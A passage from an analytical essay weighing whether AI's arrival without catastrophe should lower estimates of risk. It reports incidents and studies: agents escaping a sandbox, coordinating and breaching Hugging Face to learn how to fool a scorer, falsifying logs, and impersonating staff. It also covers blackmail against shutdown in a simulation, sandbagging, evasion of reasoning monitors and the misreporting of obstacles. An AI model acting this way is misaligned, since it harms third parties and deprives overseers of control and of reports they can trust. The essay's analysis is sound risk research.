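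Mueller's point about power is a serious problem for Yudkowsky, who thinks a clever enough system with an internet connection would easily overpower everyone. Carlsmith already accepts much of it. He warns against assuming that a system that is better than people can do anything physically possible, and he notes that AI systems might need money, computing power, laboratories or human workers, any of which people could withhold. Someone who agrees with Mueller about this could still use Carlsmith's argument but assign premise 5 a lower probability. Lowering it from 40% to 10% reduces the total risk to about 1.3%.

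## From a quiet arrival to lower risk: the argument premise by premise

Someone who hears that AGI has arrived, and sees that life goes on, might reason as follows:

1. AGI exists.
2. People who made catastrophe arguments said that AGI would probably bring catastrophe.
3. No catastrophe has come.
4. So their arguments are probably wrong.

This argument is a reconstruction, since critics of the warnings tend to publish one or two of these lines and leave the reader to infer the rest. Cowen and a blogger called Roko come closest to stating all four. Roko was an early member of the movement that Yudkowsky helped to start, and now rejects its ideas about risk.

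Cowen asserted the first line in April 2025, when he called o3 AGI. He soon added that he didn't mind if people withheld the label, because o3 "wipes the floor with the humans" on a vast array of topics (quoted in New Savanna's *AGI, really?*, 2025). That August he was "quite pleased" with the newly released GPT-5, but he wrote in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* that it did not support the more extreme scenarios, whether destructive or utopian. This is close to the fourth line, but he did not say that it followed from the first.

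Roko goes further, calling the movement "wrong about all of its core claims around AI risk" in a list that Marginal Revolution's *Roko on AI risk* (2025) reproduces. He shared his essay *The Dissolution of AI Safety* under the heading *LLMs have almost completely negated the original reasons people had to believe in "AI Risk"*. In the discussion of the essay, one participant combines the first line with an explanation of the third, writing, "We already have aligned AGI". Another denies the second line, saying that "nobody was ever concerned about AI at our current level of capability". Yet another denies the first line and thinks we have neither AGI nor an aligned system.

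The second line comes largely from popular summaries. Truthdig's *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?* opens by mockingly announcing that AGI "is going to kill us all". Someone who has seen the warning only in that form can reasonably wonder why everyone is still alive if AGI has already arrived.

### No single meaning makes both premises plausible

The argument needs "AGI" to mean the same thing in its first two lines. The table takes each meaning in turn.

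| Meaning of "AGI" | Does it exist? | Did people warn that it would probably bring catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Weak sense | Plausibly | Rarely |
| Economic sense | Unproven | Some did, but gradually and only with wide adoption |
| Strong sense | Little evidence, except perhaps in computer security | Often |
| Superintelligence | No | Very often |

The first line is most plausible if "AGI" is meant in the weak sense, and the second if it is meant in the strong sense or as superintelligence. No row supports both lines, so the argument equivocates on "AGI".

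The word "probably" also makes the second line misdescribe Carlsmith's argument, whatever AGI means. He put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%, and later raised that to more than 10%. If powerful AI arrived and nothing terrible happened, that would be the outcome he thought most likely.

The equivocation is easier to see if we replace "AGI" with what it means in each premise. The first premise is then that some models can competently do most tasks that people can pose in words or images. The second is that people warned about systems that can plan and act unaided for long periods, at or above expert level, in fields such as hacking and weapons research. Even if both premises are true and no catastrophe has come, we have learned very little about the systems people warned about.

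In correspondence that a writer called Milan posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, Andrew Conner imagines, as an analogy, people in the nineteenth century looking forward to an "artificial general machine". Machines turned out to be far better than people at digging holes and about as good at washing dishes, but they still struggle to make clothes. If someone had warned that a general machine would put tailors out of work, a critic could not have refuted the warning by calling a steam shovel a general machine and noting that tailors still had plenty of customers.

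A better version of the argument avoids the equivocation by changing the second line. Some early writers expected AGI to turn itself into a superintelligence very quickly. The Deep Dish, a blog by a former believer in AI doom, describes a scenario in which AGI starts to rewrite its own code as soon as people build it and, in the worst cases, kills everyone within hours. If AGI in the weak sense was supposed to start this process, the process should have started by now.

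But the process needs a system that is good at AI research, and a model can be competent at most tasks without being that good at this one. The 2026 essay *On AI Doom* proposes doing end-to-end AI research better than most human researchers as a practical sign of AGI, and says that more scaling and refinement of existing methods would probably not be enough to get there. The better version of the argument does count against anyone who expected broad competence and research skill to arrive together. Models became broadly competent years before anyone could plausibly call them good researchers, which has given people more time than that expectation allowed.

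Critics of the warnings also disagree about the first line. The Deep Dish says that a "true AGI" must have its own goals and be able to create new explanations, and that current AI meets neither condition. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* also says that AI companies are not close to building a system that could threaten humanity. These writers are reassured because they think AGI is still far off, whereas Roko and Cowen are reassured by what has already arrived. These are not independent reasons for comfort, since at most one can be right under any single definition of AGI.

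People who worry about AI can make the same mistake in reverse, by dating AGI in the weak sense and then attaching the dangers of the strong sense to that date. Milan complains that everyone now says AGI is poorly specified and then discusses when it will arrive. Musk's lawsuit over GPT-4 did much the same. *On AI Doom* avoids this mistake. It defines AGI as AI at least as good as an average professional at virtually all economically valuable cognitive tasks, and gives it a 40% chance of arriving within ten years. It treats superintelligence, which it says a takeover would probably require, as a separate question, so the 40% is not an estimate of the chance that a machine able to overthrow humanity will exist by then.

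### What survives without the word

Most of Roko's list doesn't depend on the word AGI, which makes it a better case than the four lines. He compares the movement's old claims, one at a time, with how language models turned out. For example, early writers expected AI minds to be completely alien, but developers trained the models on human language. Early writers also feared that a machine would not understand human values until it was too powerful to correct. Instead, models learned a great deal about human values well before they became superhuman.

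Several people in the discussion of Roko's essay object that understanding values is different from caring about them. One describes a man who studies the law exhaustively so that he can commit as many crimes as possible. Another replies that a language model has no persistent hidden state in which to plot, and that if it consistently produces text that reflects human values, it cares in the only way a text generator can.

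This seems a fair answer for a chatbot that replies to one question and keeps no memory of it, but it is much less convincing for agents. As another participant points out, a developer can turn a good enough model into an agent by repeatedly running one prompt that tells it to pursue a goal with certain tools. People would do this because they want systems that get things done.

Roko's argument about speed is stronger. He says the early movement feared that a single AI in someone's basement could rewrite itself within minutes or hours and design a weapon that killed everyone before morning. Progress has instead required exponentially growing spending on data and computing power. This is strong evidence against the basement scenario, but weaker evidence against a fast takeoff inside a company that already owns the data centres. Roko also says that superintelligence in a basement is "information-theoretically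 impossible", which is too strong a claim. A human brain learns from far less data than a language model does, so today's methods are evidently not the most efficient possible.

He is also partly right that AI can be corrected. A model can't stop its developers from changing it through further training, which counts against the idea that AI will resist every attempt to fix it. But this holds only while the developers control every copy that matters, because retraining their own copy doesn't change one that has been stolen or has escaped.

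The essay *How Hard a Problem is Alignment* shows how someone can accept much of this without claiming that AGI has arrived. Its author has become less worried over the past five years, mainly because of the properties of language models and progress in aligning them. This evidence is about how particular systems learn and behave, so it is directly relevant to whether AI will have aims that nobody intended.

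### Sacks and the missing takeoff

David Sacks, then the White House's special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, made a related but different argument on Saturday, 9 August 2025. "The Doomer narratives were wrong," he wrote on X. In his account, those narratives predicted that the leading model would improve itself, leave its rivals behind and quickly become a godlike superintelligence. Cowen quoted the post in full under the title "David Sacks is correct". Sacks made these main observations:

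- The leading models get similar scores on benchmarks.
- Companies keep overtaking one another, which he thought should be impossible if one of them had achieved a rapid takeoff.
- Models are specialising, for instance in coding, in maths or in personality.
- Open-source models offer 80–90% of the capability at 10–20% of the cost.
- Models are "still at zero" at setting their own objectives, and people have to prompt them heavily and check their work.

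Sacks calls AGI overhyped and doesn't claim it has arrived, so he avoids the equivocation in the four-line argument. Cowen's endorsement of Sacks's post is odd, since Cowen had said four months earlier that AGI was already here.

A takeoff starts from roughly human-level AI. If that doesn't exist yet, the lack of a takeoff so far is almost no evidence about whether one will happen later. Sacks's observations count for more against people who expected runaway self-improvement to begin well below the human level.

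They also concern only one kind of catastrophe argument. *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate* (Lichtenberg, 2025) describes the failed prediction as a single AI improving itself and leaving every competitor far behind. Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage fits this description fairly well, but neither Carlsmith's argument nor gradual disempowerment depends on a single leader.

Sacks's point that AI companies keep leapfrogging one another has held up reasonably well. *On AI Doom*, written before GPT-6 Astra appeared, calls Anthropic's Claude Mythos the most powerful language model in existence and a significant step up from earlier models. In September 2026, Astra scored about twice as high as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on the standard version of ARC-AGI-3. The economics writer Noah Smith also writes in Noahpinion's *Updated thoughts on AI risk* that no AI company seems to have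 had a monopoly so far, "even for a short period".

His point about similar scores is weaker, because Astra's lead on that test was large, at least with the standard harness. Released products are also an increasingly poor guide to what a company has. Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public because its hacking skill could do a lot of damage if misused, and gave it instead to selected security firms, infrastructure companies and banks. A laboratory with a big lead could therefore look level with its rivals to most outsiders.

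The evidence from revenue is slightly different. According to *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, Anthropic tripled its revenue in one quarter of 2026, a rate that would multiply it about 80 times if it lasted a year. Much of the company's earlier growth could be explained by a smaller firm catching up, as Sacks would expect. But if one company kept growing at anything like this rate, the market would become much more concentrated, and Sacks did warn that it might eventually shrink to a few players. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* adds that early technology leaders can also lose to a firm that does not exist yet, as happened in web search when Google arrived.

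The observation about objectives has held up worst. People still give AI agents their tasks, but the agents can choose dangerous ways to complete them, as when OpenAI's agents attacked another company without being asked to.

The most important question is whether AI is speeding up AI research, and the evidence is mixed. Altman has said that takeoff is going faster than he expected. *On AI Doom* notes that coding agents can often run experiments from start to finish, which is likely speeding up improvements. The essay also cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who is much less optimistic about current methods. He estimated that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, might need a million times more computing power to produce an improvement like the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3. Both views could be right, because agents can save researchers a lot of work even as each further gain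 in ability takes more computing power.

Close competition doesn't settle this question either, since AI might speed up every laboratory at once. Suppose the best models gain 12 points a year on some scale of ability, and the second company is three months behind. The gap is then 3 points, so the companies' scores look clustered. If progress became ten times as fast and the second company stayed three months behind, the gap would be 30 points. Today's scores may be close partly because of the current pace of progress, and they would not necessarily stay close during a takeoff.

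Sacks presents competition and open models as good news. Smith gives part of the reason. If the AI that writes the software for tractors and harvesters went rogue, people could probably use another AI to repair it. But Smith's greatest fear is a terrorist who removes the safeguards from a model close to the frontier and uses it to design and release viruses. Cheap open models with most of the capability of the best ones could make that easier. Competition and open models may therefore make catastrophic misuse more likely, even though they make a takeover by one system less likely.

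GPT-5, released two days before Sacks's post, reassured people for opposite reasons. Freethink's *The AI vibe shift* argued that "doomers" were realizing they had been wrong because GPT-5 had disappointed people, while Cowen was reassured even though he liked the model. If both a weak model and a strong one count as evidence against catastrophe, it is unclear what model would have counted as evidence for it.

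### Whether risk authors moved the threshold

A critic might answer the charge of equivocation by saying that people who had warned about AGI cheated by changing their warnings to be about superintelligence only after language models proved mild. Altman's remark in December 2024 that many safety concerns don't apply at "the AGI moment" looks like an example of this change.

The dated texts mostly contradict the charge. Good's "ultraintelligent machine" dates from 1965, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* from 2014 and Altman's own warning about superhuman machines from 2015. Roko's list is particularly good evidence because he is hostile to the movement and knew it from the inside. He says its early claims were about a "superintelligent" AI and a "threshold-crossing seed AI", not about just any broadly competent system.

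People were already saying that they were worried about future systems before chatbots had proved harmless. When Smith argued in Noahpinion in early 2023 that language models would not destroy the human race, one reader replied that no serious thinker on AI safety was worried about the current generation of tools. Several others said similar things. They were worried by the speed of progress and by what the same companies would build next. Critics of the more recent texts also read them as being about future AI. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) describes both "AI 2027", a widely read scenario, and Yudkowsky and Soares's book as being about superintelligent AI.

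There is still some truth in the charge. People who expected AGI to become superintelligence within hours had little reason to distinguish the two, so their warnings about AGI were in practice warnings about superintelligence too. The distinction matters now that we have had broad but limited models for several years. The threshold for catastrophe is roughly where it was, but AGI in the weak sense has turned out to be further from it than many early writers implied. Those writers should acknowledge that they were wrong about speed.

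Sceptics have also changed their positions. One of Smith's readers listed several arguments of the form "AGI is nowhere near, AIs cannot even do X" that progress in language models had already made outdated, and asked whether progress in physics would just lead people to make research-level physics the new test. Smith argued in 2023 that a language model could endanger humanity only by talking to people. He now says he overlooked that code is also a language, so a model that learns to write it can act as well as talk, and he has become much more worried as a result.

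### The pause letter of March 2023

The best evidence that the threshold has moved is an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which has more than 31,000 signatures. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published it about a week after GPT-4 was released. The letter called for a pause on training systems "more powerful than GPT-4". Companies have since released many such systems. If the letter predicted that the first of them would be catastrophic, it was wrong.

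It contains several kinds of statement, and only one of them is a plain prediction:

| Kind of statement | Content |
|---|---|
| Demand | All laboratories should pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments should impose a moratorium if they don't |
| Claim about what is possible | AI with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks |
| Questions | Should we let machines flood us with propaganda, automate away all the jobs, build minds that might eventually replace us, and risk losing control of civilisation? |
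| Prediction | AI will cause "dramatic economic and political disruptions (especially to democracy)" |

The demand was a precaution, like a speed limit outside a school, which makes sense even if the first driver to break it doesn't hit a child. Six months would have been a strange length for the pause if the institute had expected the very next model to kill everyone. It wanted laboratories and outside experts to use the time to agree on safety rules, including independent audits.

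The questions are harder to classify. They suggest that something terrible might happen, so a reader could easily take them as forecasts, but they give no dates, and the one about being replaced is about minds that might "eventually" outnumber and outsmart people. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published nine days later, is clearer. It kept the term AGI for more powerful systems that would compete with "humanity's best at almost any task", and explained "more powerful than GPT-4" in terms of the amount of computation used in training. The institute's threshold for AGI was therefore much higher than its threshold for the pause, and it published both in the same month.

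The letter contributed to the confusion. It mentioned propaganda and the loss of civilisation in the same paragraph, and its first footnote cited Bostrom and Carlsmith alongside researchers mainly concerned with present harms. Some of those researchers objected. One thought the letter's threshold was too high, telling Reuters in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that AI "does not need to reach human-level intelligence" to make the risks she studied worse.

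In September 2025 the institute published a second statement, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. More than 134,000 people have signed it. The institute had raised its threshold for action from anything beyond GPT-4 to superintelligence, and its demand had grown from a six-month pause to a ban with no end date. This shows a change in policy more clearly than a failed forecast of catastrophe, though a critic can fairly say that AI passed the first threshold and the institute chose another.

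### Whether anyone can test the warning

Even if nobody has moved the threshold dishonestly, people can count each harmless new model as not yet superintelligent, so a warning about superintelligence seems impossible to refute before everyone is dead. The vagueness of the word makes this worse, because people can credit a superintelligence with whatever ability their scenario requires. *On AI Doom* takes the danger of a takeover seriously, but finds some "god-like" descriptions of superintelligence unreasonable and asks how much any mind could work out from a few observations of the world.

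Stating the threshold in terms of abilities can answer much of this complaint. Smith does this for the scenario in which machines dispense with humanity. He thinks an AI would need a long memory and control of mining, chipmaking, data centre construction and robot manufacturing. Anyone can check how much of this production still depends on people. Smith thinks a great deal does, because robotics is still fairly rudimentary.

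Researchers can also measure some dangerous abilities while those abilities are still developing. Smith quotes a report on a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories, on which virologists with PhDs averaged 22.1% in their own areas and o3 scored 43.8%. This doesn't show that o3 could help someone make a weapon, because answering questions about an experiment is easier than carrying it out. But a person who had named expert-level virology as a warning sign would have had a specific result to check.

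This answer has two limits. A test of ability can show that a system is close to the threshold, but not what will happen after it crosses it. The tests may also understate what a model can do. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment* says that researchers have already demonstrated "sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance, by misaligned models asked to help with alignment research.

Still, the parts of the warning about earlier stages can be tested, and some already have been. If language models had resisted every attempt to retrain them, or had shown no grasp of human values, Roko could not have written most of his list. He marks two of the old claims as still pending. One is that nobody will ever be able to stop people from tricking models into ignoring their safeguards, and that such tricks could one day unleash a superintelligence. Developers and hackers test the first half of that claim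 every day, but they can't yet test the second half because current models aren't superintelligent.

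## Whether the arrival has been harmless so far

The argument from a quiet arrival also needs its third premise, that no catastrophe has come. This is true, since AI has not killed or permanently disempowered humanity. But people often read the premise more broadly, as meaning that AI has done no serious harm or that AI systems have behaved well, and the evidence for those claims is much weaker. A system can try something dangerous and fail, doing little harm but still behaving as the warnings predicted.

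### The evidence for calm

In October 2025, Altman said that more than 800 million people used ChatGPT every week. With that many users, even a one-in-a-million chance of disaster per user per week would have meant about 800 disasters a week, which people would have noticed. Ordinary conversations with a chatbot are therefore not dangerous on the scale that catastrophe arguments describe. They may still do serious harm to individuals. In August 2025, the parents of a sixteen-year-old, Adam Raine, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to his suicide.

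The effects on employment seem to be small overall but possibly large for young workers. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of pay and hours. It found no significant effect in any of the occupations and ruled out average effects larger than 1%. In August 2026, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen updated their "Canaries" study of American workers. They found no widespread displacement, but employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. Both results could be right, because the Danish surveys date from 2023 and 2024, and an average over all ages can hide a problem among the young. A 19% gap is bad for people looking for a first job, but people can recover from this kind of harm.

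People have also suspected AI of harm it probably didn't cause. In November 2026, outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, United Airlines and the US Federal Aviation Administration. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said a technology contact thought superintelligence could be responsible. According to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*, investigations have instead pointed to a router installation at the aviation agency, a software bug at JPMorgan and a network-capacity problem at Microsoft.

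The developers' own risk ratings are still fairly reassuring, but less so than before. The summary of Anthropic's June 2026 system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model, first rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models as "low". Anthropic then corrected this to "very low", so the difference evidently matters to the company. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, repeated the "very low" rating for the earlier model. In September, Anthropic changed its assessment to "low rather than very low", citing greater uncertainty after "recent incident disclosures". This change is more credible because a company that sells these models has little commercial reason to make it.

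OpenAI grades its models on specific dangerous abilities, not on the overall chance of catastrophe. In July 2026, it reported that none of its GPT-5.6 models reached the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model the company has released that does, according to the passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The model also meets the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity and the "High" threshold for biological and chemical risks. OpenAI says it has applied its strongest safeguards yet. The public can therefore use this model without a catastrophe only if the safeguards work or nobody with access both wants to cause one and is able to.

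### What the years since GPT-4 have tested

The timing of the calm matters a great deal, because AI systems can now do much more on their own. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures this with a "50% time horizon". Its researchers give a model tasks, mostly in software, and estimate how long each would take a skilled person. The horizon is the length of task that the model completes half the time. Task length here means the person's working time, so a model with a two-hour horizon might finish a two-hour task in ten minutes.

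METR's "Time Horizon 1.1" (January 2026) lists a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart at 16 hours or more, which is at least 270 times GPT-4's horizon.

These figures are rough. METR says that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and a correction to its method in March 2026 reduced the values for recent models by up to 20%. A 50% success rate is also a low standard. A model with an independent 50% chance at each of ten 16-hour tasks, and no second attempts, would complete all ten about one time in a thousand. So a long horizon on METR's tasks doesn't show that a system can run a month-long project, let alone that it is AGI in the strong sense.

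Still, a good record from systems that can work unaided for only minutes is very weak evidence that systems able to work for hours will stay within their instructions. GPT-4 could hardly have carried out a break-in lasting several days in 2023, whatever its aims were, because it would have got stuck almost at once. If most of the 800 million people who used ChatGPT each week in 2025 were asking for recipes or help with an email, they weren't testing this either. The period in which anyone could have observed large numbers of systems that work for hours is short, and it mostly falls in 2026.

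### An experiment with blackmail

Before there were many real incidents, researchers tried to provoke the behaviour in simulations. Anthropic's June 2025 study "Agentic Misalignment" tested 16 models from several developers as email agents at fictional companies. In the best-known scenario, the model has a goal, such as promoting American competitiveness, and reads emails showing that an executive plans to shut it down that afternoon and is having an affair. Nobody tells it to use the affair to prevent the shutdown.

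Most of the models blackmailed the executive at least some of the time. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Explicit instructions against such behaviour reduced the rates but came nowhere near eliminating it.

The scenario was highly artificial. Anthropic's researchers deliberately left the model few ways to protect its goal other than blackmail, and they put the affair where the model could hardly miss it. They also said they knew of no such case in real use. The model might have treated the scenario as a story in which blackmail was the obvious next step. However, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real and in only 6.5% of the runs in which it stated that it was in a test, which counts against this explanation.

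Anthropic says its models since late 2025 almost never blackmail anyone in this test. That is reassuring if the training changed how the models behave in general, but less so if they have learned to recognise the test. The 2025 figures show how much recognition can matter. The problem remains, since OpenAI reports, in passages Mowshowitz quotes, that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated than GPT-6 Astra did.

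### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents did something comparable outside a simulation. OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit security flaws, and had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents escaped the isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production server processes, took full control of at least one machine, obtained passwords and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

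OpenAI says the incident did not affect its own customers' data or its products. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also says that some agents copied private data from Hugging Face into a public dataset, and that others later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. This was a serious security breach at two companies, so it is wrong to say that nothing bad has happened. But it did far less damage than the trillion dollars' worth in Carlsmith's fourth premise.

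OpenAI invited two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to study how the agents behaved. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had found one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

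The agents' motive was strange, and it takes a few steps to explain:

1. Many of the agents had a task that was impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another came from those 198.
2. The agents soon worked out how to produce the answers without doing the tasks.
3. They believed that the automated scorer would also check how they had got an answer, and would fail them for cheating.
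4. They hoped that data held at Hugging Face would show them how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it.

The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version didn't check how an agent had reached its answer, so they gained nothing from the attack and could have submitted the answers they already had.

Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to understand the scorer, and less to steal answers. OpenAI puts more emphasis on agents looking up solutions. The distinction hardly matters for Hugging Face, but it matters more for the debate about risk, because an agent that studies whoever is checking its work in order to deceive them is closer to what catastrophe arguments describe than one that copies an answer sheet.

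Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised that the attack was out of scope and unethical, and joined anyway because they thought it would help the group's research. Of the 533 agents that had been in contact with the group for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon took part. The finding that agents understood what they were doing contradicts an earlier report in Fortune, which suggested in July that the AI hadn't known it was hacking. Fortune also quoted a Hugging Face employee who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", and the employee may well be right that damage wasn't the aim.

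Some agents also falsified the record of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found clear signs of this in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. All the examples they saw were small trials, and the agents' stated reasoning was always about fooling the automated scorer, not people. The true number could be higher, because the researchers had to rely on AI agents, which they say are often unreliable, to read most of the transcripts.

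### Other incidents of 2026

Anthropic searched its own records and found similar cases. On 30 July it disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured security tests dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). One of them, Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026*, counts five known cases across OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta by September. Cross also cites a study by the UK's AI Security Institute in which agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs (about 8%).

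The incidents continued through the autumn. In September, Forlini (2026) reported on the first disclosures under a new OpenAI policy in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*. In October, about 40 agents run by the research company Trajectory Labs probed the live website of Epoch AI, maintainer of the FrontierMath test, for administrators' passwords and confidential grading records. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* reports that some of them pretended to be staff. Trajectory Labs says the agents used Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI could not confirm this.

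On 18 November OpenAI disclosed a less dramatic case. One of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient but never ran them, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. OpenAI isn't sure why the agent wrote them, but suspects a side effect of training the model to resist malicious instructions.

Consumer products have caused trouble too. Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data* reports that Meta's agent Muse read an employee's private messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The employee found out when Muse reminded them to reply to one. Meta called Muse's unprompted behaviour "isolated incidents".

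It is hard to say how many incidents there have been. California, one of a dozen states suing OpenAI, alleges 80 that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes. These figures don't count the same thing, because the 80 are incidents alleged in a lawsuit, while an "episode" may be anything from an odd command in a sealed test to a break-in. Even the lower figure is too high to treat the Hugging Face incident as a one-off.

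In late September OpenAI held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company said the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization", or at telling users what kind of work it had done. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI also paused training of its most capable systems, and resumed only after cutting off the models' internet access. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November.

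This is some of the best evidence for the calm side, because a company found a flaw of the kind people had warned about and gave up a release over it. But the repair seems to have been incomplete. OpenAI says in its system card that GPT-6.2 Astra performs about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but is more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reports on its work. That resembles one of the two faults that led the company to hold back GPT-6.1.

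### Early signs or badly designed tests

A sceptic can explain much of this record as poor test design, because it isn't very surprising that some agents cheat and escape when a test rewards cheating and doesn't contain them. OpenAI gave agents impossible tasks, left out safeguards it uses in its products, and didn't isolate the agents properly. It says its usual safeguards would have detected the attack as unsafe. The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that the company never meant to release. The agents that probed Epoch AI also had an impossible task, along with repeated instructions never to stop or give up.

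This explains why the incidents happened when they did, but it doesn't make them irrelevant. Customers also give agents impossible tasks, usually by accident. In May 2026, two months before the attack, an OpenAI agent was supposed to fill in a spreadsheet using files it could not open. It tried to break through the restriction on its internet access. The agent was in routine training on office work, not a hacking test. OpenAI also found that complicated forms of cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the prototype, and that training then reinforced them. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company concluded that alignment had failed as much as security had.

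It is also only partly true that the developers found and corrected the problem. Agents began leaving messages for one another on 12 May, and by the end of that month an internal team had noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but the staff on call advised that the test need not stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such missed signals. OpenAI detected the suspicious activity that led it to discover what had happened on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had publicly reported a break-in. People did correct the failure, but slowly, and the agents were not trying especially hard to hide.

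OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". One of the outside investigators, giving a personal view in Planned Obsolescence, calls it a major warning shot and says it may be the last we get. The computer scientist Stuart Russell says that "significant loss of control events" are already happening. Amodei forecast in September that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, but nothing close to that has happened so far.

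The incidents match several predictions of the catastrophe arguments. The agents pursued an aim nobody had intended. They sought passwords and access because these were useful for that aim, and some tried to deceive the system checking them. None of this required malice, as proponents of the arguments had said. But the agents' aim was to pass a test, and the attack faded after a large share of their runs ended on 12 July. Agents seeking lasting power would have needed a way to outlive their runs. The investigation did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, so we can learn little from the incident about how far such agents would go to avoid correction.

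If test design was most of the problem, better training and better tests should have largely solved it by now. The results are encouraging but uneven. In a test that imitated the conditions of the attack, OpenAI reported that misbehaviour fell from about 55% for GPT-5.6 Sol to zero for GPT-6 Astra. In a simulation of more than 54,000 ordinary coding tasks, OpenAI found that Astra drew roughly half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. Perhaps OpenAI fixed the particular failure that had embarrassed it and left much of the underlying tendency in place. The coding tasks may also contain a wider mixture of faults, some of which are harder to remove.

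Test scores can't show whether the arrival has been harmless if models behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. The news site Transformer quotes OpenAI's admission that if GPT-6.2 Astra deliberately underperformed in secret, "we would likely be unable to catch it". OpenAI also reports that, in some tests, Astra is better than its predecessor at evading the monitors that read its reasoning.

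Outsiders could check some of this, but they have had limited access so far. OpenAI chose the dates that Wijk and colleagues examined and could remove non-public information from their report, though they say the report discloses any important removals. In November, OpenAI gave four organisations longer-term access to its laboratories. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objects that the assessors have "very narrow scopes" and can't read the staff's internal messages. OpenAI says it expects to deepen the arrangement over time. METR will use its access to study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. That should show more about how these tendencies arise than another test of a finished model would.

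## How much a quiet arrival should change an estimate of the risk

AI has come into wide use without a catastrophe, which is some evidence that more capable systems will be safe. But some AI agents have broken into other companies' computers, and that is some evidence against this. Probability theory can help people decide how much weight to give each observation, if they are willing to put numbers on difficult judgements.

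### Updating by likelihood ratio

A **likelihood ratio** is the probability of an observation if a hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 30% chance that a used car has a faulty gearbox, and she drives it round the block without trouble. If a car with a faulty gearbox would manage that nine times in ten, and a sound one always would, the ratio is 0.9, and she should lower her estimate only to about 28%. A day on mountain roads is a much better test. If a faulty gearbox would survive that one time in ten, and a sound one always would, the ratio is 0.1, and a day without trouble should lower her estimate to about 4%.

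The calculation uses odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 30% equals odds of 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. The new odds are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

The example below applies this to AI, using made-up figures. The hypothesis is that AGI in the strong sense would be catastrophic by default, meaning it would lead to catastrophe unless people took much better precautions than they take now. Suppose someone gives this a 30% probability. That is not a 30% chance of catastrophe, because people might take the precautions or never build such a system.

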